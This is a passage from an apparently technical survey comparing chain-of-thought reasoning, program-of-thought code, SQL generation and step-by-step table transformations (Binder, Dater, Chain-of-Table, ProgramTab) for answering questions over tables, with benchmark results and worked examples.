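A second experiment helps separate the effect of exact arithmetic from the effect of writing a program. Chen and colleagues tested PoT with the variables renamed a, b and c, and then with the program replaced by a single equation. The interpreter did the arithmetic in both versions.

| Method | GSM8K | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | 63.1 | 40.4 |
| One equation, run by the interpreter | 45.8 | 58.9 |
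| Program with variables a, b, c | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Full PoT | 71.6 | 64.5 |

On FinQA, having Codex write a single equation for a program to calculate gave 18.5 of the 24.1 points that PoT gained over CoT, so most of the benefit came from exact arithmetic. On GSM8K, the same method scored 17 points below CoT. Those problems are hard mainly because the model must work out what to calculate, and Codex needed to write intermediate steps, in words or code. Meaningful variable names added 11 points on GSM8K but only 3 on FinQA.

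### The counter-evidence from TableBench

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared CoT, simulated code and PoT on TableBench. Code looked much less useful for the best models. The scores below are ROUGE-L, except for charts, where they are the percentage that passed a test of the plotted values.

| Questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo: CoT | Simulated code | PoT | GPT-4-Turbo: CoT | Simulated code | PoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
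| Fact checking | 60.0 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
| Numerical reasoning | 23.5 | 23.2 | 42.1 | 53.0 | 44.3 | 49.3 |
| Data analysis | 34.4 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 34.6 |
| Charts | 10.0 | 4.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| Overall | 30.9 | 31.4 | about 39 | 51.3 | 44.3 | about 45 |

PoT nearly doubled GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on numerical questions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o did better with CoT in every category, including the numerical one. A chart always requires code, so in the chart row even CoT means reasoning in words and then writing code that the testers ran.

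PoT's lower score doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo reasoned worse in code, because only 78.67% of its programs ran and it had no chance to repair the rest. If the programs that crashed scored zero, those that ran averaged between 57 and 59, compared with CoT's 51.3 on all the questions. That comparison favors PoT, since programs probably crash more often on harder questions. But PoT would match CoT if the crashed programs averaged only 25 to 30 after repair. Giving the model the error message and another try could achieve this, although it would turn PoT into a tool loop.

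TableBench questions take an average of 6.26 reasoning steps. With e at 0.787, the inequality above implies that CoT does better if the model gets each step right more than about 96% of the time. This is a rough guide, because some of those steps involve reading rather than calculation, but a strong model can easily reach 96% on simple sums.

Programs that failed to run were a far bigger problem for weaker models. In *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 51 models on financial calculations, Mixtral-8x22B scored 31.4% with CoT but 10.8% with PoT because it couldn't consistently write programs that ran. Zhao and colleagues found that crashes explained the poor PoT results of models whose programs ran less than 60% of the time. Above 80%, accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the reasoning. Comparisons of the two methods should therefore report the share of programs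 that ran as well as the final score. Better code or a retry is needed when that share is low, but wrong answers from programs that run call for better reading or planning.

### Why simulated code fell behind

On numerical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 23.5 with CoT, 23.2 with simulated code, which no interpreter runs, and 42.1 with PoT, where an interpreter ran the code. PoT's gain seems to have come from running the program, because writing code without running it did not improve the score.

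For GPT-4-Turbo, simulated code scored 8.7 points below CoT on the same questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the method's weak results to the model having to guess the code's output. A command that sorts a table or groups its rows can produce a lot of output, and the model has to predict all of it correctly before moving on. When reasoning in words, it could name just the two rows that matter. GPT-4-Turbo was already good at calculating in words, so switching to simulated code could lower its accuracy more than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

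Fact checking was an exception. Simulated code raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on this task by nearly 16 points, perhaps because writing a filter such as "country equals Belgium" made the model look up the condition more carefully. GPT-4-Turbo, which needed less help, gained under 2 points.

### Which questions suit code

*FinanceMATH* provides a more detailed test. Its 1,200 problems require university-level knowledge of finance, and 40% of them include a table, usually a very small one. The answer is always a number, which should suit code well. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 60.9% with CoT and 67.0% with PoT. GPT-4-Turbo, which had done worse with PoT on TableBench, did better with it here. The topics differed a great deal, as these scores from CoT to PoT show:

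| Topic | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 38.9 → 59.7 | 50.0 → 68.1 | 50.0 → 76.4 |
| Management | 56.6 → 72.2 | 57.6 → 69.8 | 52.7 → 76.6 |
| Derivatives | 42.2 → 49.8 | 30.7 → 53.1 | 34.6 → 48.8 |
| Accounting | 64.8 → 50.7 | 55.2 → 56.6 | 56.6 → 58.0 |
| All topics | 50.9 → 56.2 | 47.0 → 58.2 | 46.8 → 60.3 |

PoT added about 18 to 26 points on quantitative problems but almost nothing on accounting, where GPT-4-Turbo lost 14 points. One of the printed problems suggests why. Company A raises its stake in Company B from 15% to 50%, and the model must calculate the change in A's total liabilities under "proportionate consolidation", which adds A's share of B's liabilities to its own. A's liabilities rise by 25, from 1,200 to 900 + 0.5 × 650 = 1,225. Any of these models can do the arithmetic easily, but they need to know the rule and realise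 that it doesn't apply to the earlier 15% stake. Explaining the rule in words first may well help with that.

Zhao and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from Llama-3-70B and attributed 27 to misunderstood financial concepts, 19 to arithmetic and 3 to misreading the table. If the same proportions held on the main test, where the model got 64% of the problems wrong with CoT, perfect arithmetic could have added about 24 points. PoT added 14, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 49.7%. The sample is small, but the shortfall could be explained if writing code introduced some new mistakes while removing the old ones.

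The experiment probably makes PoT look somewhat better than it is, because Zhao and colleagues limited every output to 512 tokens. That is enough for a six-line program but could cut off a long explanation before it reaches the answer.

Despite its title, *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is more about which programs a model can learn from than about which questions suit code. The researchers scored each program's complexity by multiplying a structural measure by a logical one. The structural measure covers how many elements a program has, how many kinds, and how deeply they are nested. The logical measure includes E − N + 2, where N is the number of steps in a flow chart of the program and E is the number of arrows between them. A program that runs straight from top to bottom, like the revenue example, scores 1 on this part, and each simple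 "if" or loop adds 1.

Bi and colleagues then trained LLaMA models on 1,700 programs of low, medium or high complexity. Models trained on the medium programs did best on four sets of word problems. The simplest programs contained little beyond plain text, and the most complex seemed too hard to learn from. The difference nearly disappeared in the largest model, which had 65 billion parameters. These results weakly support the idea that code works best for tables when a short, direct program can express the solution, and they suggest that this matters less for large models. The support is weak because none of the problems included a table, and training a model on programs is different from asking it to write one.

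*TReB* (2025), a set of 26 table tasks, divides the work similarly, using reasoning in words for summaries and titles, executed code for retrieving data and calculating, and alternating steps of both for complex tasks. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't hold for every model. *MATA* (Hyeon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran CoT, PoT and text-to-SQL on TableBench with 20 models, without letting any of them repair its code. The two commercial models followed the expected pattern: CoT did better on fact checking and interpretation, and code did better on complex arithmetic and totals.

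The 18 open models were much less consistent. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral did best with SQL, Qwen2.5 with CoT, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained for programming, with PoT. The general Qwen2.5 models did badly with PoT at 3 and 7 billion parameters but much better at 14 and 32 billion. Hyeon and colleagues conclude that question type alone can't determine the best method. For a small open model, whether it was trained to write code may matter more.

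### Other languages and reworded questions

A program looks much the same whatever language the question is in, so PoT may help more in other languages than in English. In *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments*, Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025) trained four small Llama models on English solutions to word problems and tested them in ten languages. Models trained to write programs beat those trained on CoT in 39 of 40 comparisons. CoT won the other by 0.2 points, in Swahili on one model.

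Llama3-8B's average accuracy rose from 44.8% with CoT to 53.5% with PoT. It gained 5.6 points in English and 6.8 in Swahili, so English stayed about 34 points ahead. Having a program do the arithmetic evidently did little to help the model understand questions in Swahili. Some languages caught up a little, such as Russian, which gained 15.2 points. The study used word problems without tables, so it doesn't show what happens when the question and column headings are in different languages.

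Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, changed the surface details of mathematics problems while keeping their underlying structure. Every model they tested, including reasoning models, became much less accurate. Training on programs made the models more consistent across versions of a problem but didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy, because the models had often learned to give the same wrong answer each time. So when programs written for two phrasings of a table question give the same answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is right.

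### How the gap has moved

On TabMWP, the school problems with small tables, Codex scored 65.2% with CoT and 73.2% with PoT in 2022. Hyeon and colleagues later ran both methods on 23,007 TabMWP questions with Phi-4, an open 14-billion-parameter model. Their counts of correct answers work out to 73.0% for PoT, nearly the same as Codex's score, and 93.8% for CoT. CoT did better even though Phi-4 could revise its programs after seeing their output. CoT also led by 15 points on WikiTableQuestions and 26 on TabFact.

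The size of this reversal may be misleading. The questions came from the public training portions of these sets, so Phi-4 may have been trained on some of them, and a program that prints 5.0 when the reference is 5 can be marked wrong under exact match. Still, a great many such cases would be needed to explain a 21-point lead on TabMWP, where the calculations are simple enough for a current small model to do in words.

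Code keeps an advantage on harder calculations, even with reasoning models. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) divides its questions into three levels of difficulty. The table gives accuracy with CoT, then with PoT.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 → 89.2 | 91.1 → 89.8 | 83.2 → 85.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 88.8 → 88.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 77.3 → 84.0 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 85.6 → 87.0 | 86.2 → 86.9 | 71.4 → 83.6 |

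On easy and medium questions, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other. On hard questions, PoT led by between 2 and 12 points, and the model that scored lowest when reasoning in words gained the most. OpenAI's o1 gained 8 points on the hard questions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller open reasoning model, scored lower with PoT at every difficulty level, including by 8 points on medium questions. Reasoning ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use code well.

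These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones calculate better still. The pattern fits the compounding-error argument that, as p approaches 1, an interpreter helps much only when n is large. Code is still better for totals over hundreds of rows, regressions, solving equations, and questions where a small rounding error matters. Reasoning in words suits questions that depend on what a column means, which accounting rule applies, or whether a claim agrees with the table. A strong model should calculate a growth rate from two clearly labelled cells about equally well with either method.

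Newer TableBench results suggest that even simulated code has become viable for small models. Wizwand's *Numerical Reasoning on TableBench (test)* (2026), a page that tracks published scores, lists Qwen3-4B at 61.5% with simulated code. That is a striking result for a model with 4 billion parameters, although it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 44.3 in 2024, which was a ROUGE-L score. In Wizwand's overall ranking, *Table Question Answering on TableBench (test)* (2026), six of the top eight entries use CoT, though that may partly reflect which methods people chose to run.

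Code also answers many questions that CoT gets wrong, despite CoT's higher average. On WikiTableQuestions, Phi-4 answered 71% correctly with CoT, 56% with PoT and 36% with SQL, but at least one of the three was right on 82%. Always selecting a correct answer when one was available would have added 11 points to CoT's score. Hyeon and colleagues built a system that runs several methods and picks an answer. It reached 59.5% exact match on TableBench with GPT-4o and 62.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of three earlier systems scored 55.6% with GPT-4o and 61.9% with Claude, so the new selection method made almost no difference with Claude.

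## Does it help to reason in words before writing a query or program?

A model can also write a plan in words and then turn it into a query or program. For database questions, the most careful test so far found no reliable gain from planning first over writing the code directly. Other studies report gains of up to 9 percentage points, but they mostly compare one style of reasoning with another, or train the model on worked plans first.

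### What a plan could add

Spider, an older set of text-to-SQL questions on about 200 databases, includes this one: which dogs are of the rarest breed, and what are their names and treatment dates? To answer it, a model has to find the tables for dogs and treatments and join them by matching rows on a shared column, the dog's ID. It has to interpret "names" as the dogs' names, not the breeds'. It also has to count the dogs of each breed to find the rarest. A SQL query starts with the columns to return, so a model that writes the query without planning has to choose those columns before it has written anything about tables or conditions. Planning in words first lets it make these choices in a more natural order.

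But a plan can't supply information missing from the prompt. If two breeds tie for rarest, the reference query returns only one of them, though the question doesn't specify this. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) covers four kinds of unclear choice: which column a word refers to, which table, whether the query needs a join, and whether the database already stores a total that the query could calculate. Listing the options may help a model identify the ambiguity, but the model may still have to guess.

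Missing information seems to cause many of the errors. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared SQL with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Wrong filter conditions were the most common error in both, making up 32.7% of SQL errors and 31.7% of pandas errors. Models often went wrong on vague dates or unstated thresholds. When the researchers let each model ask a clarifying question, answered by a second model that could see the correct query, accuracy rose markedly in both SQL and pandas.

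### Early prompts and the cost of detail

Researchers began using CoT for text-to-SQL in 2023, with *Divide and Prompt* (2023) among the first attempts. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Chain of Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL*, soon showed that the style of the steps mattered a great deal. They gave Codex eight worked examples and tested it on 1,034 Spider questions:

| Steps before the query | Accuracy |
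|---|---|
| None | 63.2% |
| A description of each clause of the query | 56.8% |
| Simpler sub-questions, each answered in SQL in turn | 66.0% |
| Simpler sub-questions, then one query | 67.4% |
| The same, naming the tables and columns for each sub-question | 68.4% |

(The scores are a strict form of execution accuracy. It runs each query on many generated databases, so a query that gets the right result by luck will usually fail on one of them.)

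On the question about dogs, the clause-by-clause plan sorted the breeds from most common to rarest and returned the breed's name instead of the dog's. Codex then translated this faulty plan accurately into SQL. Tai and colleagues concluded that detailed steps give a model more chances to make a mistake that carries through to the query. The clause-by-clause scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across different choices of examples, so the size of the loss is uncertain. *ACT-SQL* (2023) used less detailed steps that only linked phrases in the question to tables and columns.

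### A controlled test on 304 questions

Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (October 2026). They took their questions from *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 to rewrite each BIRD question in two ways. The "novice" version uses everyday business language and averages 14 words, about the same as the original. The "expert" version averages 58 words and spells out the tables, columns, filters and form of the output.

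Leelar and colleagues sampled up to 10 questions at each difficulty level from each database and kept 304. They asked for both SQL and pandas code, using eight prompts:

- **Direct generation** asked for code with no written steps.
- **Four CoT prompts** asked for the same eight planning steps, written in English prose, SQL fragments, Python fragments or pseudocode (an informal notation that looks like code).
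- **Three controls** put ready-made text into the prompt. One used unrelated filler of about the same length as a plan. Another used a template plan for the question with its words scrambled. The third used a coherent plan for a different question, from the same database where possible.

They tested six configurations: GLM-4-32B, Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 26B with reasoning mode off and on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning budgets of zero and 24,576 tokens. These produced 87,552 results. The table shows percent accuracy on the original wording, averaged over the six configurations.

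| Text before the code | SQL | pandas |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct generation) | 33.4 | 22.0 |
| Steps in English prose | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Steps in SQL fragments | 34.6 | 23.4 |
| Steps in Python fragments | 34.8 | 21.9 |
| Steps in pseudocode | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| Control: filler | 34.6 | 22.6 |
| Control: scrambled plan | 35.4 | 22.9 |
| Control: plan for another question | 34.9 | 22.0 |

None of the other seven prompts differed significantly from direct generation in any combination of configuration, wording and language, after correction for the 252 tests.

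The results also don't support the common advice to have a model "think in SQL" before writing SQL. Writing the steps in the same language as the final code gave no significant advantage in any of the 36 tests. On average, steps written as SQL fragments helped pandas slightly more than SQL, and steps written as Python fragments gave the lowest pandas score in the table.

The choice of language made a larger difference. With direct generation and the original wording, SQL beat pandas by 8 to 16 points in every configuration. Hu and colleagues explain that a database handles details such as missing values by its own rules, while a pandas program has to spell them out. In Hill and colleagues' tests, SQL also led for eight of nine models. The exception was Gemma 4 26B, whose SQL failed to run 16.4% of the time. That model did better with SQL in the newer study by Leelar and colleagues, perhaps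 because they allowed up to two repair attempts.

The wording of the question mattered most. With direct generation, average SQL accuracy was 27.5% on the novice wording, 33.4% on the original and 91.7% on the expert version. Part of that jump is artificial, because GPT-5.2 wrote the expert versions from the correct queries and included much of the solution. Strict scoring probably widened the gap too. Leelar and colleagues required the output to match the reference after some tidying, whereas Hill and colleagues had a model judge whether the two were equivalent. Hill and colleagues reported 63.4% for SQL on the original wording, though with a different mix of models and questions. If many answers failed because of an output format that the question didn't specify, better planning couldn't have fixed them, so CoT had less room to help.

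### Why a scrambled plan did as well as a real one

The scrambled plan scored 1.4 points above direct generation, averaged over SQL and pandas on the original wording. It was the only control whose gain in this pooled comparison was significant after correction. It scored about the same as the coherent steps in prose, with a difference of 0.2 points in its favor.

Scrambled words can't convey the order of steps, so a model can improve this much without a usable plan. Leelar and colleagues suggest that the prompt's format and some task-related words may be enough to change how a model writes code. If so, they may also cause part of any small gain from genuine CoT. Extra length alone is a less convincing explanation, because the filler's gain of 0.9 points was not significant.

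The controls did not prevent the models from reasoning, however. After reading the ready-made text, they still wrote an average of 8.6 to 10.2 steps of their own, and those steps may have produced some of the gain. Separating the two would require giving a model the scrambled text and then allowing it to write only code. (Whether written steps determine a model's answers more generally is a separate question.)

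The effect was largest for SQL on the novice wording, where the scrambled plan raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.6%. That was 5.0 points higher than with filler and 4.4 points higher than the average of the four CoT prompts. Perhaps the scrambled text supplied useful words that the vaguer questions lacked. Leelar and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

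### Switching the reasoning mode on

Turning the model's reasoning mode on or off had clearer effects than asking for written steps. Leelar and colleagues compared the two settings in 96 tests, and 16 differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Fifteen of these were gains for Gemma 4, 14 of them on pandas. With direct generation on the original wording, turning the mode on raised Gemma 4's pandas accuracy from 19.7% to 26.3%. Its SQL accuracy rose from 36.2% to 37.8%, which was not significant.

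The other difference was a drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's SQL accuracy, from 41.1% to 33.2% on the original wording, when reasoning was turned on and the prompt contained a plan for the wrong question. The model may have given the irrelevant plan more weight when it reasoned for longer, but the study didn't examine the hidden reasoning.

These gains are smaller than most of those from turning on reasoning when the table is in the prompt. This may be because much of the benefit in that setting comes from working through the cells, which the database or pandas program does here.

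### What the null result can rule out

With 252 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would look significant by chance if no prompt had any effect. Leelar and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, though it also makes real effects easier to miss.

The study could miss a real gain of several points. Suppose a prompt changes the outcome on 30 of the 304 questions in one test. If that were the only test, fixing 21 answers and breaking 9 would be significant, a net gain of 3.9 points. If it were instead the only real effect among the 252 tests, the prompt would have to fix 26 answers and break only 4, a net gain of 7.2 points. GLM-4 gained 4.6 points on SQL with prose steps and the original wording, which could be a real improvement that the study was too small to confirm.

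There are other hints of small effects. The four CoT prompts gave an average gain of 1.6 points on SQL with the original wording (95% interval 0.2 to 2.9), but this was also not significant after correction. Effects in opposite directions may also partly cancel out. For example, GLM-4 lost about 6 points on pandas with prose or SQL steps when the questions had expert wording. In a statistical model of all the results, the effect of the prompt varied with both the wording and the configuration, but the model included the controls, so the variation may not come from CoT alone.

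A large general benefit looks unlikely for these models. Across all wordings and both languages, CoT averaged 43.3% and direct generation 42.9%, but CoT used about 44% more tokens. The study doesn't show that the two are equivalent, because that would have required choosing in advance how small a difference to ignore.

The study also ran each combination only once, with the settings that make output as repeatable as possible, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. The open models were mid-sized, and none of the models is near the current frontier. The repair attempts may have hidden one benefit of planning, since direct generation got another chance when its code crashed. All four CoT prompts followed the same eight-step outline, so the study compared notations for a plan but not ways of breaking up the question.

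### Do the reported gains conflict with it?

Guo, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Agentic Workflows*, tested a different way of breaking up the question, telling models to divide it into smaller problems, solve each one and combine the results. On 500 BIRD questions, this raised execution accuracy from 51.6% to 61.0% for o4-mini and from 55.0% to 59.6% for GPT-4o. The baseline already used CoT and could repair failed queries, so these are gains over ordinary reasoning, not over direct generation. The choice of baseline can matter a lot, since in Tai's results one CoT style did worse than no steps and another did better. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in both studies, the new instructions added just 2 points.

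Other gains come from training. Thaker and Bresler (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 solutions written by GPT-4o. When the solutions included a query plan, which lists the operations a database would carry out, the model scored 45.0% on the same 500 questions. When they included free-form reasoning instead, it scored 36.9% overall but did better on questions that needed joins. The plans were more than three times as long as the free-form reasoning, so their length may explain some of the gain.

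The same study gives weaker evidence that reasoning beats no reasoning. A model trained only on correct queries scored 34.3%, but Thaker and Bresler tested it with a prompt asking for a query plan, which it hadn't been trained to write. The same mismatch lowered the score of the model trained on free-form reasoning by 7.7 points, so the 34.3% may well be an underestimate. Before any training, the small model scored only 17.0% with the plan prompt, so asking an untrained small model for an elaborate plan is risky.

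Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*. They trained one version of Qwen3-Coder-30B always to reason before writing SQL and another never to do so. With one answer per question, both scored 56.9% on BIRD, which agrees well with Leelar's result. With self-consistency over eight answers, the version that reasoned scored 59.8% and the other 57.8%. Jang and colleagues attribute this gap to different chains of reasoning producing a wider range of queries to vote on. A third version, which learned to reason mainly on harder questions, did slightly better than both, scoring 57.2% with one answer and 60.2% with voting.

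*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, from February 2026, puts the reasoning in comments inside the program. The model writes a `# PLAN` comment, then pandas operations with short comments such as `# FILTER` or `# AGGREGATE` above them. After training on programs in this style, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 70.9% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 67.6% for Repanda, an earlier system that writes a single line of pandas without comments.

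Most of that difference disappears when both methods use the same underlying model. With DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which Repanda uses, the commented programs scored 68.0%, a lead of 0.4 points, or about 17 questions. Even this small gain may not come from the comments, because the newer method also spreads the work over several lines and trains the model to handle messy cells, such as numbers stored as text.

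One of its worked examples asks for the average attendance at six events. Table-R1, a model trained to reason about tables in words, correctly adds the figures to get 5,532 but gives the average as 918.67. The commented program returns the correct answer, 922, but it would return the same answer without the comments. To measure what the comments add, researchers would need to train the same model on the same programs with the comments removed, which the study didn't do.

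## What is gained by changing the table one step at a time?

Other methods cut down the table, add a column or clean up the cells before the model answers. In their original tests, three of these methods raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by roughly 7 to 19 percentage points over the same model answering directly. Newer models haven't reliably shown the same gains. Chain-of-Table, the best-known method, did worse than plain CoT in later tests, mainly on questions with numerical answers.

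### Binder, Dater and TabSQLify

Suppose a table lists shirts with their sales and country of manufacture, and someone asks for the best-selling shirt made in North America without chemicals. SQL can sort the shirts by sales, but it can't tell that Mexico is in North America unless the table says so. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, dealt with this by putting calls to the language model inside the query. Their method, Binder, would produce something like this:

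```sql
SELECT Shirt FROM t
WHERE f("North America?"; Made_in) = 'yes'
  AND f("No chemicals?"; Shirt) = 'yes'
ORDER BY Sales DESC LIMIT 1
```

Each `f` call sends a column to the model, which answers the same small question about each value. The answers form a new column that SQL can filter like any other. Binder also works with Python, and another kind of call returns a single value instead of a column.

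About 20% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions can't be written in plain SQL. On those in the development set, Codex scored 31.2% with SQL and 41.3% with Binder. Direct prompting scored almost as high, at 40.3%, but it reached only 53.4% on the remaining questions, where Binder scored 71.8%. Binder's main advantage was therefore handling both kinds of question. Cheng and colleagues also checked 100 questions beyond plain SQL that both SQL and Binder had answered correctly, and found that 33% of the SQL programs had reached the answer by accident, compared with 12% for Binder. Binder failed most often because Codex had left out a model call that the query needed.

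*Large Language Models are Versatile Decomposers* (Ye, Hui and colleagues, 2023) presents Dater, a method that splits both the table and the question. Codex first selects the rows and columns to keep. It then breaks the question into short statements with blanks for the numbers. For a claim that the Minnesota Wild hockey team played more games at home than away, the statements are "{...} times minnesota played at home" and a matching one for away games. SQL queries count the games to fill in the blanks, and Codex judges the claim from the smaller table and the completed statements.

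Dater's queries can correct a miscount. Codex with CoT, when asked for the number of listings from three towns, counted one for each and answered 3. Dater's queries showed that the third town had three listings, which made the total 5.

Dater scored 65.9% on WikiTableQuestions, 18.3 points higher than Codex answering directly (47.6%). Removing the table-splitting step lowered Dater's score by 2.0 points, and removing the question-splitting step lowered it by 4.5. These losses needn't add up to the full gain, because the two steps may partly do the same job, but much of the gain is still unexplained. Dater also used self-consistency, which may account for some of the rest.

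*TabSQLify* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2024) is simpler. The model sees the column names and the first three rows, and writes a SQL query that returns a smaller table instead of the final answer. It then answers from that table in a second call. If the question is how many more passengers flew to Los Angeles than to Saskatoon, for example, the query only needs to fetch the two rows with 14,749 and 2,282 passengers, and the model does the subtraction.

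A query written from three sample rows can easily miss something about the data. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Binder looked for games where the winning team was exactly "kansas state" and found none, because the cells in that column also contained the score.

### A Chain-of-Table sequence

Chain-of-Table, by Wang and colleagues, makes smaller changes and shows the model the result of each one. It has five operations: add a column, select rows, select columns, group rows and count them, and sort. In each round, the model chooses an operation, a separate call to the model fills in the arguments, and a program applies the operation to the table. When the model chooses to stop, a final call answers the question from the last table.

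When planning, the model writes out all the remaining operations, but the program uses only the first. The model writes the later ones without seeing how the table will change, so they are less reliable.

Here is how it could work on a table of the first five finishers in a cycle race, with the question "Which country had the most riders in the top four?"

| Rank | Cyclist | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alejandro Valverde (ESP) | Caisse d'Epargne |
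| 2 | Alexandr Kolobnev (RUS) | Team CSC Saxo Bank |
| 3 | Davide Rebellin (ITA) | Gerolsteiner |
| 4 | Paolo Bettini (ITA) | Quick Step |
| 5 | Franco Pellizotti (ITA) | Liquigas |

The nationality is inside the cyclist's cell, so the model first chooses `add_column(Country)`:

| Rank | Cyclist | Team | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alejandro Valverde (ESP) | Caisse d'Epargne | ESP |
| 2 | Alexandr Kolobnev (RUS) | Team CSC Saxo Bank | RUS |
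| 3 | Davide Rebellin (ITA) | Gerolsteiner | ITA |
| 4 | Paolo Bettini (ITA) | Quick Step | ITA |
| 5 | Franco Pellizotti (ITA) | Liquigas | ITA |

Next, `select_row(1, 2, 3, 4)` removes the fifth rider:

| Rank | Cyclist | Team | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alejandro Valverde (ESP) | Caisse d'Epargne | ESP |
| 2 | Alexandr Kolobnev (RUS) | Team CSC Saxo Bank | RUS |
| 3 | Davide Rebellin (ITA) | Gerolsteiner | ITA |
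| 4 | Paolo Bettini (ITA) | Quick Step | ITA |

Then `select_column(Country)` removes everything except the countries:

| Country |
|---|
| ESP |
| RUS |
| ITA |
| ITA |

The operation `group_by(Country)` counts them:

| Country | Count |
|---|---|
| ESP | 1 |
| RUS | 1 |
| ITA | 2 |

Finally, `sort_by(Count)`, from large to small, puts Italy at the top:

| Country | Count |
|---|---|
| ITA | 2 |
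| ESP | 1 |
| RUS | 1 |

The model then stops and answers "Italy".

The program does the counting and sorting, but the model wrote the country codes and chose the rows. If it had written ESP beside Bettini's name, the program would have counted two Spaniards without raising an error. The final step can fail too. Wang and colleagues' own version of this example asks about the top ten, where Italy and Spain tie with three riders each. The last table shows the tie, but the printed answer is only "Italy".

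In the original tests with PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, Chain-of-Table beat CoT by 6.5 to 6.9 points on WikiTableQuestions and by 6.7 to 14.8 points on TabFact. Grouping was the most important operation on WikiTableQuestions, where removing it lowered PaLM 2's score from 67.3% to 61.9%. On TabFact, selecting rows and selecting columns mattered most, and removing either one lowered the score by at least 4 points.

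About 90% of the WikiTableQuestions items used two to four operations with PaLM 2:

| Operations in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 95 | 1,308 | 1,481 | 1,084 | 341 |
| TabFact | 4 | 547 | 732 | 517 | 223 |

On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy generally fell as chains got longer, though only slightly between four operations and five. Chain-of-Table beat CoT by up to 11.6 points and Dater by up to 7.9, and it led both at every length. The model chose how many operations to use, so a long chain may reflect a hard question or a poor plan. Either way, the lead at every length suggests that the method helped with more than the easiest questions.

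### ProgramTab: cleaning the table before querying it

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramTab*, published in July 2026, tackle the kind of messy cell that defeated the Kansas State query. One of their examples is a table of the Houston Oilers' 1981 football season, with results such as "w 27-20". To count the wins in SQL, the query has to extract the "w" as well as do the counting. ProgramTab separates these jobs into five stages:

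1. A small model scores each row for relevance to the question, and the ten best rows stand in for the whole table in later prompts.
2. The main model selects the relevant columns.
3. It writes Python code that puts values into a consistent format, sets the data type of each column and adds new columns if necessary.
4. It breaks the question into steps, writes SQL for each step and combines them into a final query.
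5. It answers from the query's result, with a short explanation.

The top ten rows contained the answer for only 86% of the questions tested, but the Python and SQL run on all the rows, which limits the harm. If either crashes, the system reruns that stage up to five times.

By the final stage, the average table has shrunk from 183 cells to 4 on WikiTableQuestions and from 101 to 15 on TabFact.

With GPT-3.5, ProgramTab scored 70.3% on WikiTableQuestions and 85.9% on TabFact. Removing the cleaning stage lowered these scores by 10.9 and 4.3 points. Writing the SQL without intermediate steps lowered them by 5.3 and 1.8 points. This benefit from planning is larger than the one Leelar and colleagues found for database questions, but they tested much stronger models than GPT-3.5.

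Guo and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers from each test set and sorted them into four types: missing columns, faulty cleaning code, faulty SQL, and mistakes in the final reasoning. Most were code or SQL errors, especially on WikiTableQuestions. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-3.5 for writing the code and queries, it avoided many of these errors, so ProgramTab should benefit from models that are better at programming.

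### Do stronger models still benefit?

The table below gives percent accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, then on TabFact. The Codex scores are from Ye and colleagues and the PaLM 2 scores from Wang and colleagues. The other columns combine scores from Wang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Cao and Liu's *TableMaster* (2025).

| Method | Codex | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
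| Binder | 61.9 / 85.1 | 54.9 / 77.0 | 56.7 / 79.2 | 58.9 / 84.6 | 50.5 / 78.2 |
| Dater | 65.9 / 85.6 | 61.5 / 84.6 | 52.8 / 78.0 | 58.3 / 81.0 | 43.5 / 81.6 |
| Chain-of-Table | – | 67.3 / 86.6 | 59.9 / 80.2 | 55.6 / 84.2 | 62.2 / 85.6 |
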